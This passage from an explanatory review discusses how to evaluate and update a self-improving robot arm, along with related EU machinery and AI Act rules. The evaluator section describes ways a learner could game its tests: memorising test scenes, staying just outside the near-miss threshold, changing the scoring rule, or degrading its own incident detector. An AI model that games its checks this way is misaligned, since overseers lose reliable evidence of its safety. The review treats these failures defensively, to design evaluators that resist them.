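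In the only test that ran two rounds, the first improved recognition of overcast weather and the second improved recognition of fog. Accuracy on snowy scenes fell slightly in the second round, so even two rounds did not fully preserve every skill.

The method would need further changes before use on a robot. Each constraint covers the average loss on one task, so a rare failure near a person's hand may barely change the average for putting cups away. The owners would have to treat putting cups away with a hand nearby as a separate task with its own constraint. They would also need a loss that reflects danger, because a policy can copy stored demonstrations more accurately and still collide in situations its own movements create. The constraint could make a candidate more likely to pass the release test, but the test would still be necessary.

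### An evaluator that the learner cannot reach

*Who Improves the Robot?* distinguishes a robot's internal checks from an independent evaluator. A self-improving robot uses the internal checks to decide which updates to keep, and it may revise those checks. The evaluator is a set of tasks with a scoring rule that the learning system cannot read, train on or change.

The review's main argument is that a check is not a reliable test of its own revisions, because a revised check may meet its own standard without being better. Suppose the kitchen arm uses a learned camera detector to count incidents, and an update makes the detector miss dark-handled knives. The incident count falls, so more updates pass, including dangerous ones. A contact sensor inside a dummy hand would reveal the problem because the update cannot alter the sensor. To compare an old and a new internal check, the evaluator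 tests the policies that pass each one.

Each restriction prevents a different kind of misleading score. An arm that trains on the test scenes may memorise them. If it can read the scoring rule, it may learn to keep the blade just outside the distance that counts as a near miss. If it can change the rule, it can pass without changing its behaviour. Using one model to both propose actions and judge their safety is also risky, because a single perception error can affect both the proposal and the judgement.

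Even when the scenes are kept secret, every test result reveals something about the evaluator, and a team that repeatedly adjusts its policy in response gradually fits the policy to the test. The review therefore also recommends controlling how much feedback the learner receives. This applies whether people retrain the robot or it improves itself.

The evaluator also has to cover more scenes as the robot learns new tasks, which makes old and new scores hard to compare. People outside the learning system can add scenes with knives, for example, and then either retest earlier policy versions on the larger set or compare versions on a fixed subset. The fixed subset makes comparison easy, but the team would still need to keep some unused scenes in reserve.

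### When test results expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) makes a related argument about language models. Developers usually freeze a model's weights, evaluate the model and then deploy it. If the model keeps learning from its users, the evaluation soon no longer describes the model in use. In one example, a coding assistant learns that people who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate reason. Over thousands of conversations, it starts to refuse less often, although nobody attacked it or intended the change.

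The argument is much weaker for a robot updated in discrete, tested versions. According to the essay itself, an evaluation of a frozen model remains valid until the next update, when evaluators can test again. If the kitchen arm's weights change only in the workshop and every new version passes a release test, the tested policy is the one that runs.

A failure monitor that keeps learning between releases can differ from the tested version as soon as it records one outcome. Even a frozen system can enter conditions that the test did not cover, such as a wet floor or worn gripper pads. *Who Improves the Robot?* therefore advises stating the tested conditions so that monitoring can detect when they no longer hold. The robot must then slow down or stop while a safe response is still possible.

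The Oxford essay proposes logs of what a system has learned, separation between stable and learning parts, and limits on how far a system may drift before it is evaluated again. For a robot, limits on measured behaviour would be more useful than limits on weight change, which would be a poor measure of danger because new command scaling can change the arm's movements while the weights stay the same. The team could also repeat the tests with provoked failures whenever the learning monitor's alarm threshold has moved by more than a set amount.

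### Restoring the old version

Rollback means replacing a faulty new version with an earlier one. It limits how long a problem lasts, but someone has to notice the problem first, and rollback doesn't undo an injury.

To roll back an update, the team must restore the old policy's complete package, including its command scaling and monitor. Before releasing the new version, the team should practise the whole rollback and briefly test the restored system.

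Switching policies in the middle of a task can be unsafe too. An old policy trained only on cups may have no safe response if it takes control while the arm is holding a knife halfway through a loaf. It is safer to first bring the arm to a state from which the old policy can continue, for instance by having a person take the knife. *Who Improves the Robot?* also points out that restoring a policy cannot repair a mechanical fault or reverse a change in friction. If worn gripper pads cause the drops, the old policy may drop cups as well, and the owners need to repair the gripper or run the robot in a reduced mode.

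### What European law requires

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, covers safety components that learn. Most of it applies from 20 January 2027, according to the consolidated text of 29 May 2026. Its definition of a safety component includes software that a company sells separately to protect people, if the software's failure would endanger them and the machine can work without it. A learned failure monitor sold as an addition to the kitchen arm could meet this definition.

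Two of the regulation's higher-risk categories cover safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and similar systems built into a machine. According to a European Parliament summary, a manufacturer cannot approve either without a third-party assessment.

The regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a frozen network. Cristal Standards (2025), an industry blog, applies it to trained models that no longer learn, because their complex behaviour developed during training, but this is not an official interpretation. The regulation refers to a machine's "learning phase" and to hazards from its intended evolution, wording that more naturally fits systems that change after sale.

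Several requirements bear directly on updates:

- The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that it can foresee from the machine's intended evolution.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, even during learning, where this could create a hazard.
- A self-evolving machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.
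- The machine must be able to keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. For self-evolving machines, data on the decisions of software-based safety systems must remain available for one year.
- Objects that the machine is holding must not fall, which also matters for the design of a safe stop.

Teaching a cup-handling arm to use a knife could therefore take it outside its defined task, unless the manufacturer planned for this. An unplanned digital change can also count as a "substantial modification", but only if it affects safety and requires certain additional protective measures. The regulation excludes some machines, including research machinery for temporary laboratory use and household appliances covered by certain electrical or radio equipment laws. An arm sold for home use might count as one of these appliances.

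The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also has rules for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. As adopted in 2024, it requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. Such documentation resembles a release plan that states which updates the team expects and their limits.

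The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amendment, reduced the AI Act's role for machinery. It entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, explains that the amendment moves machinery to a part of the Act where the technical obligations for high-risk AI do not apply directly. So in principle, a manufacturer does not need a separate assessment under the AI Act, and an industrial arm falls mainly under the machinery rules.

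The deadlines for many other high-risk systems have moved to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union's amendment to the AI Act, also narrows what the Act means by a safety component. A system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended only for convenience or better performance do not qualify. So a failure monitor counts as a safety component if its maker sells it to protect people, but not if the maker sells the same network only to save time on failed tasks.
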